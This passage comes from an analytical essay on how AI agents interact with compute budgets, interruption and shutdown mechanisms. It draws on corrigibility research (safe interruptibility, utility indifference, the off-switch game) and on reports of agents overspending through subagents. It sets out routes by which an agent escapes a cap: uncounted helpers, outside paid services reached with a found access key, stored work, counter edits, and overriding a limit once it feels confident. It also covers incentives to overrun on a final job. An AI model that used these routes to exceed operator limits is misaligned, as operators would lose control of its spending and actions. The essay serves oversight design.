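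| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated job, cheats in both places | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real job, cheats only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The highest-scoring agent behaves well in the simulation to cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

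The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignore every change to the agent's actions, whether it comes from a supervisor or from drunkenness. An agent trained to ignore its harness could therefore also fail to avoid damage to itself, unless the designer treats the damage as an event in the environment. The designer can do this with the whisky, but not with every kind of override.

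Developers mostly train language models on the total score of each attempt, using policy-gradient methods like the one in *DAPO*. Leike and colleagues group policy-gradient methods with Sarsa as algorithms that learn to avoid interruptions unless modified. So if being stopped by the harness lowers its score, a language-model agent should, by default, learn to take the harness into account.

### Why a fixed budget is a harder case

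Orseau and Armstrong had earlier shown that Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa doesn't, and had proposed essentially the same repair to Sarsa. They describe a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the rain and the interruptions were never meant to be part of its task.

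They call an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as if no more would come. An agent that maximizes its actual rewards doesn't learn this. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 point per step on a route where an operator can interrupt it, or 0.9 per step on a route where nobody can. With γ = 0.5, the routes are worth 2 points and 1.8 points if no interruptions occur. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the interruptible route is worth at most 1.75, so a reward-maximizing agent stays on the other one. A safely interruptible agent still learns to prefer the interruptible route.

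These results don't directly cover a harness that always stops the planner at 20 units. The proofs for Q-learning require the agent to try every action in every state again and again, and this planner never gets to try a twenty-first unit. Its estimate for that unit stays at whatever number the program started with. Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by letting some interruptions fail during training. In one version, the chance that an interruption takes effect in a given state can rise as

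θ = 1 − 1/√n,

where n is the number of visits to that state. After 100 visits, one interruption in ten still fails, and after 10,000 visits, one in a hundred. A harness built this way would let the planner exceed its budget now and then, more often early in training than late.

A fixed budget is also predictable. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's shutdown every night at two o'clock, to future work. People want the agent to prepare for such an interruption so that its work suffers as little as possible, but not to resist it. An agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come can't prepare. Orseau and Armstrong think this case "may require a completely different solution".

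### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Q-learning ignores interruptions because of the way it learns. A designer who can write the agent's utility function could try to get the same result directly. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI that people might have to destroy with explosives. He proposed choosing an event, such as the detonation, and adjusting the utility of the outcomes in which it happens so that their average utility equals that of the outcomes in which it doesn't. The AI would then be indifferent to whether the event happened.

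Soares and colleagues examined a version of this for an agent with a shutdown button. Its utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + f if someone does,

where U_N measures success at the ordinary task and U_S measures how well the agent shuts down. The adjustment is

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed],

calculated for the agent's first action, before it knows whether anyone will press the button. Because f replaces whatever a shutdown loses on average, the agent expects the same utility in both cases.

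For the route planner, suppose the operator sometimes stops the search at 20 units and otherwise lets it run to 30. A plan is worth 75 points if the operator stops the search and 87.5 if not. The planner therefore receives an extra 12.5 points when the operator stops it and expects 87.5 either way. It still submits its plan when the operator tells it to, since f doesn't affect what it chooses to do after the stop. It also wouldn't give up even a hundredth of a point to change the chance of being stopped.

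A guaranteed cut-off causes trouble here too, because the adjustment uses the average result of runs that the operator didn't stop. If the harness always stops the planner at 20 units, no such runs exist. Armstrong pointed out that an agent that worked out in advance that one outcome was impossible would have to divide zero by zero. He suggested tying the event to something that stays random, such as a quantum measurement. With a fixed cap, the designer would have to supply the missing average some other way, perhaps using a model of what the planner could do with 30 units.

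### Ignoring a limit is not endorsing it

A more serious flaw, which Soares and colleagues prove, is that the indifferent agent won't sacrifice anything, however small, to make the systems it builds obey the shutdown button. In their example, an agent writes software to control construction machinery. If making the machines stop on command takes a little extra time or computation, the agent leaves that feature out.

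Suppose the route planner can build one of two successors. Successor A obeys the operator's stop, but the extra code lowers its result from 87.5 points to 87.4 when no stop is issued. Successor B ignores the stop, and the designer has set U_S at −1,000 for that case to discourage it.

| | Result if not stopped | U_S if stopped | Adjustment f | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor A | 87.4 | 75 | 12.4 | 87.4 |
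| Successor B | 87.5 | −1,000 | 1,087.5 | 87.5 |

The adjustment offsets the whole penalty, so the planner builds B for a gain of a tenth of a point. A larger penalty doesn't help, because f grows with it.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for this research. The AI shouldn't want to prevent anyone from pressing the switch, shouldn't want to cause the press, and should want to keep the switch working even if it can modify itself. Indifference fails the third aim because an agent that doesn't care whether it is stopped has no reason to preserve the mechanism that stops it. If obedient and disobedient successors give exactly the same results, the agent can approve either, so the limit may be reflectively consistent. But it isn't reflectively stable, because the agent will drop it if keeping it is even slightly inconvenient.

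The same reasoning applies to a planner that ignores its harness because of how it learned. It would have no reason to interfere with the meter, but also none to repair a broken one or make sure that the meter counts any new copy of the planner. If a job ran a little faster on a machine without a meter, the planner would use that machine, and the budget would no longer limit it even though it wasn't trying to escape.

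Armstrong had expected an indifferent AI to replace its utility function only with others that were also indifferent to the event, though he added that this was "not automatically true". Soares and colleagues report that a later version of his technique avoids the failure with successors but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

They see a conflict between two things a designer would want: that the agent act exactly as it would if nobody could press the shutdown button, and that it keep the button working. An agent that only does the first won't use any resources to maintain the button, so it also needs some measure of how much to use. The amount shouldn't be unlimited, since the agent might then use up large amounts of resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. A planner that protected its 20-unit budget this way could use most of the units to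 verify the meter.

Indifference can also give an agent a reason to want to be stopped at particular times. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. If it builds a small arm that presses the stop button whenever the coin lands tails, only the runs with heads go unstopped. Its adjusted utility is then 10, because it counts a stopped run as if it had gone as well as the average unstopped one. A planner with this utility function would want the operator to stop it on jobs that are going badly. Soares and colleagues think that basing the adjustment on what would have happened without the stop might solve this problem, but they consider the failure with successors harder to fix.

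*Corrigibility Transformation* tries to do better by breaking the tie. Each action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates to the agent's goal and one that rejects them without penalty. The method values every action as if the agent rejected updates, so the agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent them. It then adds a small constant δ to the value of the accepting version, which gives the agent a small positive reason to accept an update. Other proposals, such as the off-switch game, try to give the agent a reason to defer based on the possibility that the operator knows something it doesn't.

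### Working close to a limit that won't move

If the planner can't change when the harness stops it, it gains nothing by trying. This is true even of the fixed-length planner, which treats the cut-off as a loss. It would give up 3.6 points for a fourth step, but if no action provides one, its best policy is to use its three steps well.

A limit that an agent cannot move still affects what the agent does before reaching it. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a driver stuck in a queue of cars. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50 percent chance of moving the driver forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 percent chance, but also a 10 percent chance of a crash that ends the run. If the driver is one place from the exit with two steps left, it is better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds 90 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for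 overtaking at once. With one step left, overtaking is better, at 80 percent against 50, because running out of time is worth no more than crashing.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse a related case in which the agent's results add to or reduce a reserve, and the agent has to stop when the reserve reaches zero. An agent that pays for its own computation out of its earnings would be in this position. (A token budget is simpler, because good results don't refill it.) If the agent has a reserve b at step t, its expected total from there on is

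v_t(b) = E[ max(−b, R) ] + Σ P(b′ | b) v_{t+1}(b′).

R is the reward from the next action, and the sum covers every positive reserve b′ the agent might have afterwards. The first term encourages gambling, because the agent can't lose more than it has. The second encourages caution, because an agent that runs out earns nothing more.

The dominant effect depends on the reserve and the time left. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough reserve takes the action with the best average result. When the reserve is small and many steps remain, the agent tends to choose whatever is most likely to keep it running, even if the average result is worse. Near the end, an agent with a small reserve tends to gamble. The agent doesn't need a preference for risk to behave in these ways, because it only maximizes its expected total.

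Their main example is an assistant whose user will leave if satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1 point of satisfaction. It can give a moderate answer, which adds 10 points 90 percent of the time and otherwise loses 20. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which adds 10 points 95 percent of the time and otherwise loses 100. The average gains are 1, 7 and 4.5 points, so the user would want the moderate answer. But if only one round remains and satisfaction stands at 10, the assistant can lose at most 10 points, and the user bears the rest of any loss. The assistant therefore expects average gains of 1, 8 and 9 points, and it gives the extremely detailed answer.

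Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing, because the assistant would still lose only 10. The designer has to make a safer choice more attractive. In this case, asking for more detail would become the best option if it earned more than 8 extra points. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that this kind of repair can rule out a bad outcome if the agent has an alternative that shares no possible outcomes with the harmful action, but often no such alternative exists. Lengthening the agent's time horizon can also help, since the agent then has more to lose by running out.

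They also tested five language models that were current in early 2025 on a small game. A player starts with $1, chooses each round between a coin that always pays $1 and one that wins or loses $10 with equal chances, and has to stop when the money runs out. Over three rounds, starting with the risky coin gives an expected final sum of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the safe one, but over ten rounds it is better to start with the safe coin.

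All five models chose the safe coin in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models chose the risky coin when prompted to take as much time as they needed, and the safe coin when prompted to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose the safe coin. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as illustrations, not statistical evidence. They suggest that a model may need a fair amount of computation to work out that it can't lose more than it has, so a tight limit on thinking could make it more cautious in a game like this.

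## Passing work to subagents and outside services

A planner that can't move its cut-off may still be able to get more computation done by giving part of the job to something the cut-off doesn't apply to. It could start a second planner, or pay an online routing service to improve its draft. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts or hires to do part of its work. Delegation needs a separate test because the planner can leave its code, objective and harness unchanged and stay within its 20 units, while the job as a whole uses far more.

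### Keeping the cap to the letter

Suppose the cap counts only the planner's own units, and computation carries no penalty. After 20 units the planner has a plan worth 75 points, which it can pass to a helper that continues the search for ten more. The plan is then worth 87.5, so the planner delegates whenever handing over the job costs it less than 12.5 points. If explaining the job also takes h of the planner's own units, and the helper runs for m units at a price of p points, delegating pays when

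V(20 − h + m) − p > V(20).

With h = 2 and m = 10, the search runs for 28 units in all and the plan is worth 85.6 points, so the planner would give up as much as 10.6 points.

A budget in the objective has the same gap if it penalizes only the planner's own units. The planner that loses 1.73 points per unit stops at 20 units when it works alone and scores 40.3. If it uses two units to write instructions for a helper that searches for 40 units, it loses only 3.5 points and gets a plan worth 93.75, for a score of 90.3. The penalty therefore gives it a reason to hand over the whole job.

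Copying the limit into every helper doesn't limit the total either. Suppose the planner stops at 20 units and would build only helpers that also stop at 20, which makes its limit reflectively stable. If it starts two helpers, each of these starts two, and each of those starts two more, the 15 agents can use 300 units in total without any exceeding its limit.

Deadlines constrain a planner even less, because subagents can work at the same time. In a guide to building with its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes a main agent that finishes complex jobs sooner by handing tasks to parallel subagents and combining their results. A planner with a 20-minute deadline can use 100 units by running five subagents in parallel, each using one unit per minute.

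Subagents can account for most of an agent's computation. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, rulestack reports that a single prompt ran for 23 hours. Twenty-two subagents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, about two-thirds. A budget that counted only the main agent's tokens would have missed at least that many.

### A property the subagent need not share

This problem is not limited to budgets. Armstrong once proposed an off-switch that triggers at random and that the agent is indifferent to. The agent might build a subagent that pursues the original goal, and then switch itself off as intended, leaving the subagent running without a switch. One suggested fix was to count the result as zero if the agent switches itself off to gain from a subagent's work. That might remove one motive, but the agent could still build the subagent, and doing so would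 not directly harm the agent. The off-switch is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, like most designs that rely on indifference.

A planner with a cap in its code is in the same position. It could approve a helper with the same cap, but its design also allows a helper without one. The planner could gain up to 12.5 points from ten extra units, and it doesn't have to trust the helper's reasoning because it can measure the finished route.

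The definition of reflective stability also does not cover all delegation, because it concerns only successors. A planner that buys ten units of search from an existing routing service has not built anything or approved a successor. Its cap could meet the definition and still fail to limit the computation behind its plans. The operator therefore has to know which outside services the planner would use as well as what it would build.

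### What a budget has to count

For a budget to remain effective when an agent delegates work, it has to cover all the computation done on the agent's behalf. That includes the work of the agent's subagents and of any agents they start, the services it buys, and the programs it leaves running after the task ends.

If the planner's charge of 1.73 points per unit applies to this wider total, it no longer gains by delegating, because ten extra units from a helper add 12.5 points and subtract 17.3. The planner also has a reason to limit how much its helpers use, as it does with its successors. A planner limited only by the harness has no such reason, so the harness has to detect the helpers' work itself.

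We need a test for which computation is done "on the agent's behalf." A natural one is to count whatever computation would not have happened if the agent had acted differently. When the planner uses a search engine, we count only the small amount of computation needed to answer the query, not the enormous amount that went into the index, which the company would have built anyway. If the planner sends a similar-looking query to a routing service that runs ten units of new search in response, all ten count.

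Reusing a stored result adds almost nothing to the total. If the planner computed the result itself, the meter should have counted that work at the time. But storage lets the planner move units from one job to another. On an easy job it might stop after ten units and use the other ten to start tomorrow's search. Tomorrow's plan then gets 30 units of work and is worth 87.5 points, although the planner never used more than 20 units in a day. The cap still controls the electricity bill, but an operator who wanted to look at each plan after 20 units of search can no longer do so.

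Asking a person is harder to classify. A dispatcher who knows that a bridge is closed may improve the plan more than ten units of search would. A compute budget doesn't count human thinking, although the dispatcher's wages count towards a money budget and the wait counts towards a deadline. If the dispatcher answers by running a 30-unit search on an office computer, the test counts those 30 units. The test also counts any units that the operator adds after an honest request from the planner, but computation that the operator knowingly approves should raise the budget rather than be treated as an overrun.

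The test can also undercount. Suppose two planners order the same ten-unit traffic forecast. The forecast would still have run if either one had not ordered it, so the test counts the ten units against neither planner's budget. A meter could instead count the units against whoever places an order, or divide them among those who do, but then an agent could save units by getting somebody else to order what it needs.

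How much these cases matter depends on why the operator set the limit. An operator who wants to control a bill only needs to count what they pay for, and one who wants to keep a shared machine free for other jobs only needs to count usage on that machine. An operator who wants a chance to inspect the work before it goes further has to count everything the planner set in motion, wherever it runs.

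### Programs that cost no tokens to run

Language-model agents already build systems whose work mostly isn't counted in tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents on three tasks, such as judging how well a product matches a shopper's search, each with between 2.6 and 5.6 million items. Each agent had ten hours, one graphics processor and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached input tokens counting as a tenth.

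Asking the model about every item separately would have used far more than 5 million tokens, so the agents had to build a program that used fewer, such as a set of rules or a small trained model, and run it on the items. The token budget covered the building work and any calls the finished program made to the agent's own model. The programs almost never made such calls, so running them over millions of items usually added nothing to the count.

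On the shopping task, agents using Claude Opus 5 cost about $26 per run, compared with an estimated $17,273 for asking the model about every item. They kept about 82 percent of the score the model got by judging items one by one. In both of its runs on another task, extracting product details from listings, Claude Sonnet 5 used a small ready-made language model to answer for every item. This was clearly delegation to another model, but the token budget didn't count the small model's work. These runs scored only 0.19 and 0.11, while Sonnet 5 itself scored 0.44.

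Sonthalia and colleagues set out to measure how well agents could replace expensive model calls, so the agents weren't evading anything by replacing them. The token limit constrained the agents' own work, and the harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs when they reached it. The deadline and the single processor also limited the programs, but only until the run ended. After that, someone could use the programs to sort new items for years. That is a good outcome if the budget was meant to save money on model calls. But if it was meant to limit how much an AI system does before people review it, the agent has produced a program that can keep working after usage is no longer counted.

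### Services that the agent's own log misses

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer's account on OpenAI's forum, describes a case from July 2026. The developer had divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, under a subscription with a usage limit. One session wrote scripts that called OpenAI's models through a separately billed service, using an access key from a configuration file in the working folder. In one day the scripts used 62.2 million tokens, costing about $453, and they also called Google's models. None of these calls appeared in the agent's own request log, because the scripts ran as separate programs.

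The developer had told the agent to keep working until the batch was complete and had not forbidden paid calls. It is less clear that the agent turned to paid calls because it had reached its limit. According to the developer's line numbers for the saved transcript, the first script and a note about waiting for its results appear thousands of lines before the notice that the subscription had run out, so the session may already have been using the paid service when that notice appeared. Either way, the subscription limit held only for the usage it covered.

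The developer had also set a $600 spending limit for the whole organization, but the month's bill was $812. The developer concluded that the limit had worked as an alert rather than a cut-off. To count the use of services like these, an operator must either meter them where the provider charges for them, with a separate key for each agent, or keep the keys where the agent can't read them.

### Sharing out one allowance

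The 15 planners that used 300 units could do so because each helper brought a new allowance of 20. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose a rule that a helper's allowance must come out of its parent's. They cite a report of a four-agent research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition.

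An agent contract in their framework specifies the task's inputs and outputs, the tools the agent may use, its resources, its time, what counts as success and what ends the work. A contract can cover several resources at once, such as tokens, web searches and money. For each resource r, the total use by all agents has to satisfy

Σ c_j ≤ B,

where c_j is the amount that agent j uses and B is the budget for the whole system. When an agent hands out work, the budgets it gives its subagents must add up to no more than its own. Ye and Tan call this conservation. If every agent in a chain of delegation follows the rule, and the agents' own use counts as well, the total can't exceed the budget at the top, however many subagents there are.

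They suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent as a reserve for coordination and surprises, and dividing the rest according to how demanding each part of the job looks. Suppose the route planner gives its whole job to two helpers and expects one part to need twice as much work as the other. It keeps 2 of its 20 units in reserve and gives the helpers 12 and 6. If the first helper finishes after using 9, its 3 unused units go back to the planner, which then has 5 to give out.

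Under conservation, delegating brings no gain in the original example. Giving a helper ten units now leaves the planner with ten, so the plan still gets 20 units of search and is worth 75 points. If explaining the job takes two of those units, the plan is worth 71.3 points. Delegation can still be worthwhile if the helper searches more efficiently or if working in parallel helps meet a deadline, but it no longer enlarges the budget.

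Ye and Tan tested the rule on a system in which one agent researched a topic, another analysed the findings and a third wrote the report. The three shared a budget of at most 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. Over 50 topics, the agents' combined assigned budgets never exceeded the total, so Ye and Tan count no violations of conservation.

That result concerns the assigned budgets, and an agent can still use more than its share. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor stopped it. If the three budgets in that trial added up to the full 100,000, and the other two agents had used all of theirs, the system would have used 116,000.

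The monitor could not have prevented this, because it receives a model call's token count only after the call ends. It can block the next call but can't stop one already in progress. When several subagents run in parallel, each may be in the middle of a call that uses many tokens when the budget runs out, so the possible overrun grows with the number of subagents. Limiting the length of each answer reduces the overrun. Ye and Tan would like providers to let a client reserve tokens in advance and cancel an answer while the model is still writing it.

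Another of their experiments paired an agent that wrote programs with one that tested them, on 70 problems. Pairs with a contract could use up to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while pairs without one had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the share of problems solved fell from 60 to 53 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Since average use was so far below 50,000 tokens, most of the reduction probably came from the limit on rounds and from prompts that showed the agents how much of their budget was left. The token cap mattered more for rare runaway cases, which made token use without a contract vary enormously between problems.

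Ye and Tan's framework doesn't depend on agents wanting to save tokens. Because a subagent usually exists for only one task, they see no point in punishing it for an overrun. The monitor halts it, and the agent that divided up the budget is recorded as responsible. But the conservation rule covers only subagents started through the framework. A planner held to 20 units under that rule would still gain 12.5 points from ten units that the framework didn't count, so it now has reason to prefer helpers outside the framework.

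### When subagents spend the same money

Even if the meter covers every subagent, it has to handle several of them at once. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of language-model agents that spent more than their users intended, including cases caused by subagents.

Khan chose 21 open-source projects on GitHub, each with at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity. Each project either offered some kind of budget setting or had a report of excessive spending in its records. Khan searched those records for words such as "budget" and "runaway" and found 110 relevant entries from 2023 to 2026, 63 of which he classes as confirmed overruns. In most of the others, maintainers acknowledged that their project had no proper budget control, or users asked for one.

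This selection can show that overruns recur across projects but not how common they are. Khan also looked at 20 popular projects chosen without budget keywords and found relevant reports in 12, though only one person classified those. The largest single loss in the main catalog was about $2,150. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but a catalog of overruns would be unlikely to include such cases.

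A second rater classified the entries independently. Khan measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.837 for the kind of report, such as a fixed fault or a feature request, but only 0.44 for the mechanism behind it. The raters' labels also differ from the grouping that gives the figure of 63. That figure and the finding that 11 of the 110 entries were mainly about delegation are therefore less certain than the 0.837 might suggest.

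A typical delegation fault is a race condition, where the outcome depends on the order in which programs run. Suppose three subagents share a counter of the money left. Each checks the counter, calls the model and subtracts the price when the answer arrives. While the first waits for its answer, the other two check the same unchanged balance, so all three make their calls even though the money covers only two.

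Khan reproduced this with three parallel subagents using Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent and the cap was 60 thousandths, so only two calls would fit. A more careful counter reserved 31 thousandths before each call, a deliberately high estimate, and refunded the difference afterwards. It also used a lock so that only one subagent at a time could check the balance and reserve money. Khan also tried dividing the money into three equal shares beforehand.

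| Counter | Cap | Subagents that ran | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, updated after each call | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Three equal shares | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Three equal shares | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The counters that reserved money before each call stayed within the cap but left some of it unused. Two reservations of 31 come to 62, which is over the cap, so the shared counter rejected the second subagent's reservation, although the two calls would have cost only 46. If the second subagent had waited for the first to finish, 37 would have been left, which was enough. With equal shares of 20, no subagent could reserve the 31 it needed, so none did any work, a problem that a larger cap solved.

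Khan used a setting that makes the model's answers almost the same each time, so the 30 runs were nearly identical. They show how the fault works but don't measure how often it happens in practice. The careless counter fails whenever three calls together exceed the cap, so it would have passed the same test with a cap of 69 or more. The subagents went over the cap because of bad timing, not because of what they were trying to achieve, so the failure is no evidence that they would have removed the cap if they could.

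Khan's remedy is a software library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can treat a budget as an object with a single owner. A program can't copy the budget, spend it twice or keep using it after dividing it among subagents, and a version with the careless shared counter won't compile. A correctly locked counter keeps to the cap equally well, as Khan points out, but with the library a programmer can't forget the lock. In a test on an existing Rust framework, four subagents sharing a budget of five cents spent four cents in total. The library served them in order of arrival, so one made 11 calls and another only two.

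These guarantees hold only for programs that use the library. If an agent starts a separate script, as the Codex session did, the compiler's checks don't cover that script. The cap also depends on the provider reporting all usage, and some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on answer length doesn't cover. If a client cancels an answer partway through, the final usage figure may never arrive. The budget exists inside one running program, so subagents on several machines would need to reserve money from a shared service, which Khan outlines but has not built.

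## Reasons an agent may have to keep a limit it could remove

The route planner can gain from a larger budget, and it may be able to get one by deleting a counter or delegating to a helper whose work nobody counts. It may still have reasons to keep its limit. A few of these reasons would carry over to its successors, but most depend on things that can change, such as its information about prices or the number of jobs left.

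### A budget as evidence of what computation costs

Now suppose the planner's goal is to serve the operator, who pays for the computation, and the planner doesn't know whether each unit of search costs the operator 1 point or 3. The best amount of search is about 27.9 units at the lower price and 12.1 at the higher. If the planner considers both prices equally likely, it does best to stop at 17.9 units, which yields 35.3 points on average after costs.

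Now the operator, who knows how many points each unit deducts, sets a budget of 12 units. The planner can infer that the deduction is 3 points per unit, so it has no reason to go further. Stopping at 12 units yields 20.5 points, while running to 27.9 would yield only 1.8. Across the two possible deductions, a planner that follows such budgets averages 39.1 points per job, 3.8 more than it would without them. It would therefore reject a successor that ignored them. It would also repair a broken connection to the operator if the repair took fewer points than the budgets would add, whereas an agent indifferent to its limit would have no reason to do so.

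Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed the general case. A robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much a proposed action is worth to that person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, in which case the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. If U is the action's worth to the person and π(U) is the chance that the person allows it, the robot's incentive to wait is

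Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. A rational person allows the action only when it does some good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a person, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the robot gains information from the person's decision and loses nothing by waiting for it.

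The robot can gain from waiting only if it treats the person's decision as information. If it modelled the decision as random, waiting could never be better than the best alternative. Similarly, a planner that took its cap to be an arbitrary fact about the harness would learn nothing from it.

### When the planner trusts its own estimate more

People make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait becomes

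Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its worth, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure and the person's choices closely follow the action's worth. As the robot becomes surer, σ² shrinks and the second term, the expected loss from being overruled for no good reason, matters more. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the result, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar one in a different model. When the person has limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

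Suppose the route planner's operator picks the right budget nine times out of ten and otherwise picks the budget that suits the other price. The table shows how far the planner would search, depending on how confident it already was that a unit costs 1 point.

| Confidence that a unit costs 1 point | Units with no budget | Units after seeing a budget of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| 90% | 25.3 | 17.9 |
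| 99% | 27.6 | 25.7 |
| 99.9% | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Even the planner that started out evenly unsure exceeds its budget by about a unit, because it allows for the operator's mistakes. A planner that has studied the electricity tariff and is 99 percent sure uses more than twice its budget. If the operator never made mistakes, all four planners would stop at 12.1 units.

An agent that defers because it is uncertain about the objective may eventually gather enough evidence that it no longer has that reason to defer. Alignment researchers call this the problem of "fully updated deference". If the agent expects this to happen, it may avoid the limit now so that it will be free to act on its conclusions later. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision, but they note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn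 from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

Exceeding the budget may do no harm if the agent's conclusions are right. Suppose each unit used deducts 1 point from the operator's total, and the operator has set a budget of 12 units by mistake. A planner that takes this deduction into account and uses 27.9 units leaves the operator with 57.6 points instead of 44.5.

An agent may override a limit it should keep if its assumptions rule out the true reason for the limit. Suppose a unit costs 5 points, so the operator sets a budget of about 5 units. A planner that considers only prices of 1 and 3 takes the small budget as a sign that the price is 3, and runs to 12.1 units. The operator ends up with −3.7 points instead of 4.3. More evidence won't correct the planner, since it can only shift the planner's belief between two wrong prices. A similar problem arises if the operator chose 12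 units for a reason unrelated to price, such as wanting to look at a draft. The planner would comply only because it took the limit as a sign of the price, and would stop complying once it read the tariff.

A designer who deliberately keeps the planner unsure makes it less useful. In a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of what the person wants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from excess uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

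The planner therefore prefers to keep its budget only while the operator knows something it doesn't. It would approve a successor that read the tariff and then ignored the budget, so the limit is not reflectively stable.

### The effort of reopening a settled question

An agent that has already learned the price of computation may still have a reason not to reconsider its budget, because reconsidering takes effort. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposed a design for agents with limited computing power in which existing plans restrict what the agent thinks about. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's plans before the agent weighs them. This saves computation only if filtering uses much less of it than weighing would. A filter override lets a conflicting option through if it meets certain conditions, such as promising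 a large saving.

Bratman and colleagues give the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie plans to replace the picture tube in a broken display but finds on arrival that someone has turned the contrast down, so reconsidering the plan is clearly worthwhile. In another case, the old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better than replacing it, but working this out takes so long that Rosie should have just replaced the tube. No design can get every case right. They point out that an agent that deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well make the change without deliberating. A designer can only look for a filter on reconsideration that does well on average.

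If the route planner treats "stop at 20 units" as a settled plan, it can rule out editing its counter with almost no deliberation. If considering the edit takes two units and each unit takes one point off the score, then considering it rarely raises the score on a single job, as with the search for a lever.

With a thousand jobs ahead, one successful edit is worth about 2,640 points, so considering it once is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than about one in 700. The effort of deliberation is a good reason for not reopening the question on every job, but not for ruling it out entirely.

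In a later article, Bratman conjectures that designers of such planners might use "two-tier consequentialism", which means, roughly, judging habits of reconsideration by their results and individual decisions by those habits. A habit of never questioning the operator's limits could do well by that standard if most attempts to change them wasted effort. But Bratman and colleagues also suggest letting an agent adjust its own override, so that it reconsiders more readily after noticing too many missed opportunities. A planner that saw in its log that the cap had cut short every search would notice many missed opportunities, so it could become more willing to reconsider the cap.

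Building a successor weakens this reason further. The planner has to decide what goes into the new code anyway, and leaving out the counter takes hardly any extra thought. A limit that survives years of ordinary work because nobody reconsiders it could disappear the first time the planner rewrites its search loop.

### Keeping a limit to earn trust

An operator might give a larger budget to an agent that has kept to a small one. Suppose computation doesn't reduce the planner's score, and the planner could run to 30 units on a job with some chance that the operator won't notice. The overrun adds 12.5 points to that job. If the operator does notice, the harness will stop the planner at 10 units from then on, so each later job will bring 50 points instead of 75. With m jobs still to come and a chance q of being noticed, one overrun pays if

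12.5 > q × 25m.

With ten jobs still to come, the planner keeps its limit if the chance of an overrun being noticed is above 5 percent. With one job to come, the chance has to be above 50 percent. On the last job, the planner exceeds the limit however closely the operator watches. A promise to raise the cap to 30 units after a clean record gives the planner more to lose, so the two thresholds fall to 3.3 and 33 percent, but the planner still exceeds the limit on the last job.

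If both sides know which job is the last, trust can break down before they reach it. The operator expects the planner to overrun on that job and has the harness enforce the cap, so a clean record gains the planner nothing there. The planner then has no reason to protect its record on the job before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first. An uncertain end date avoids this. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated encounters to future work, so it doesn't show how far this reasoning applies to off-switches.

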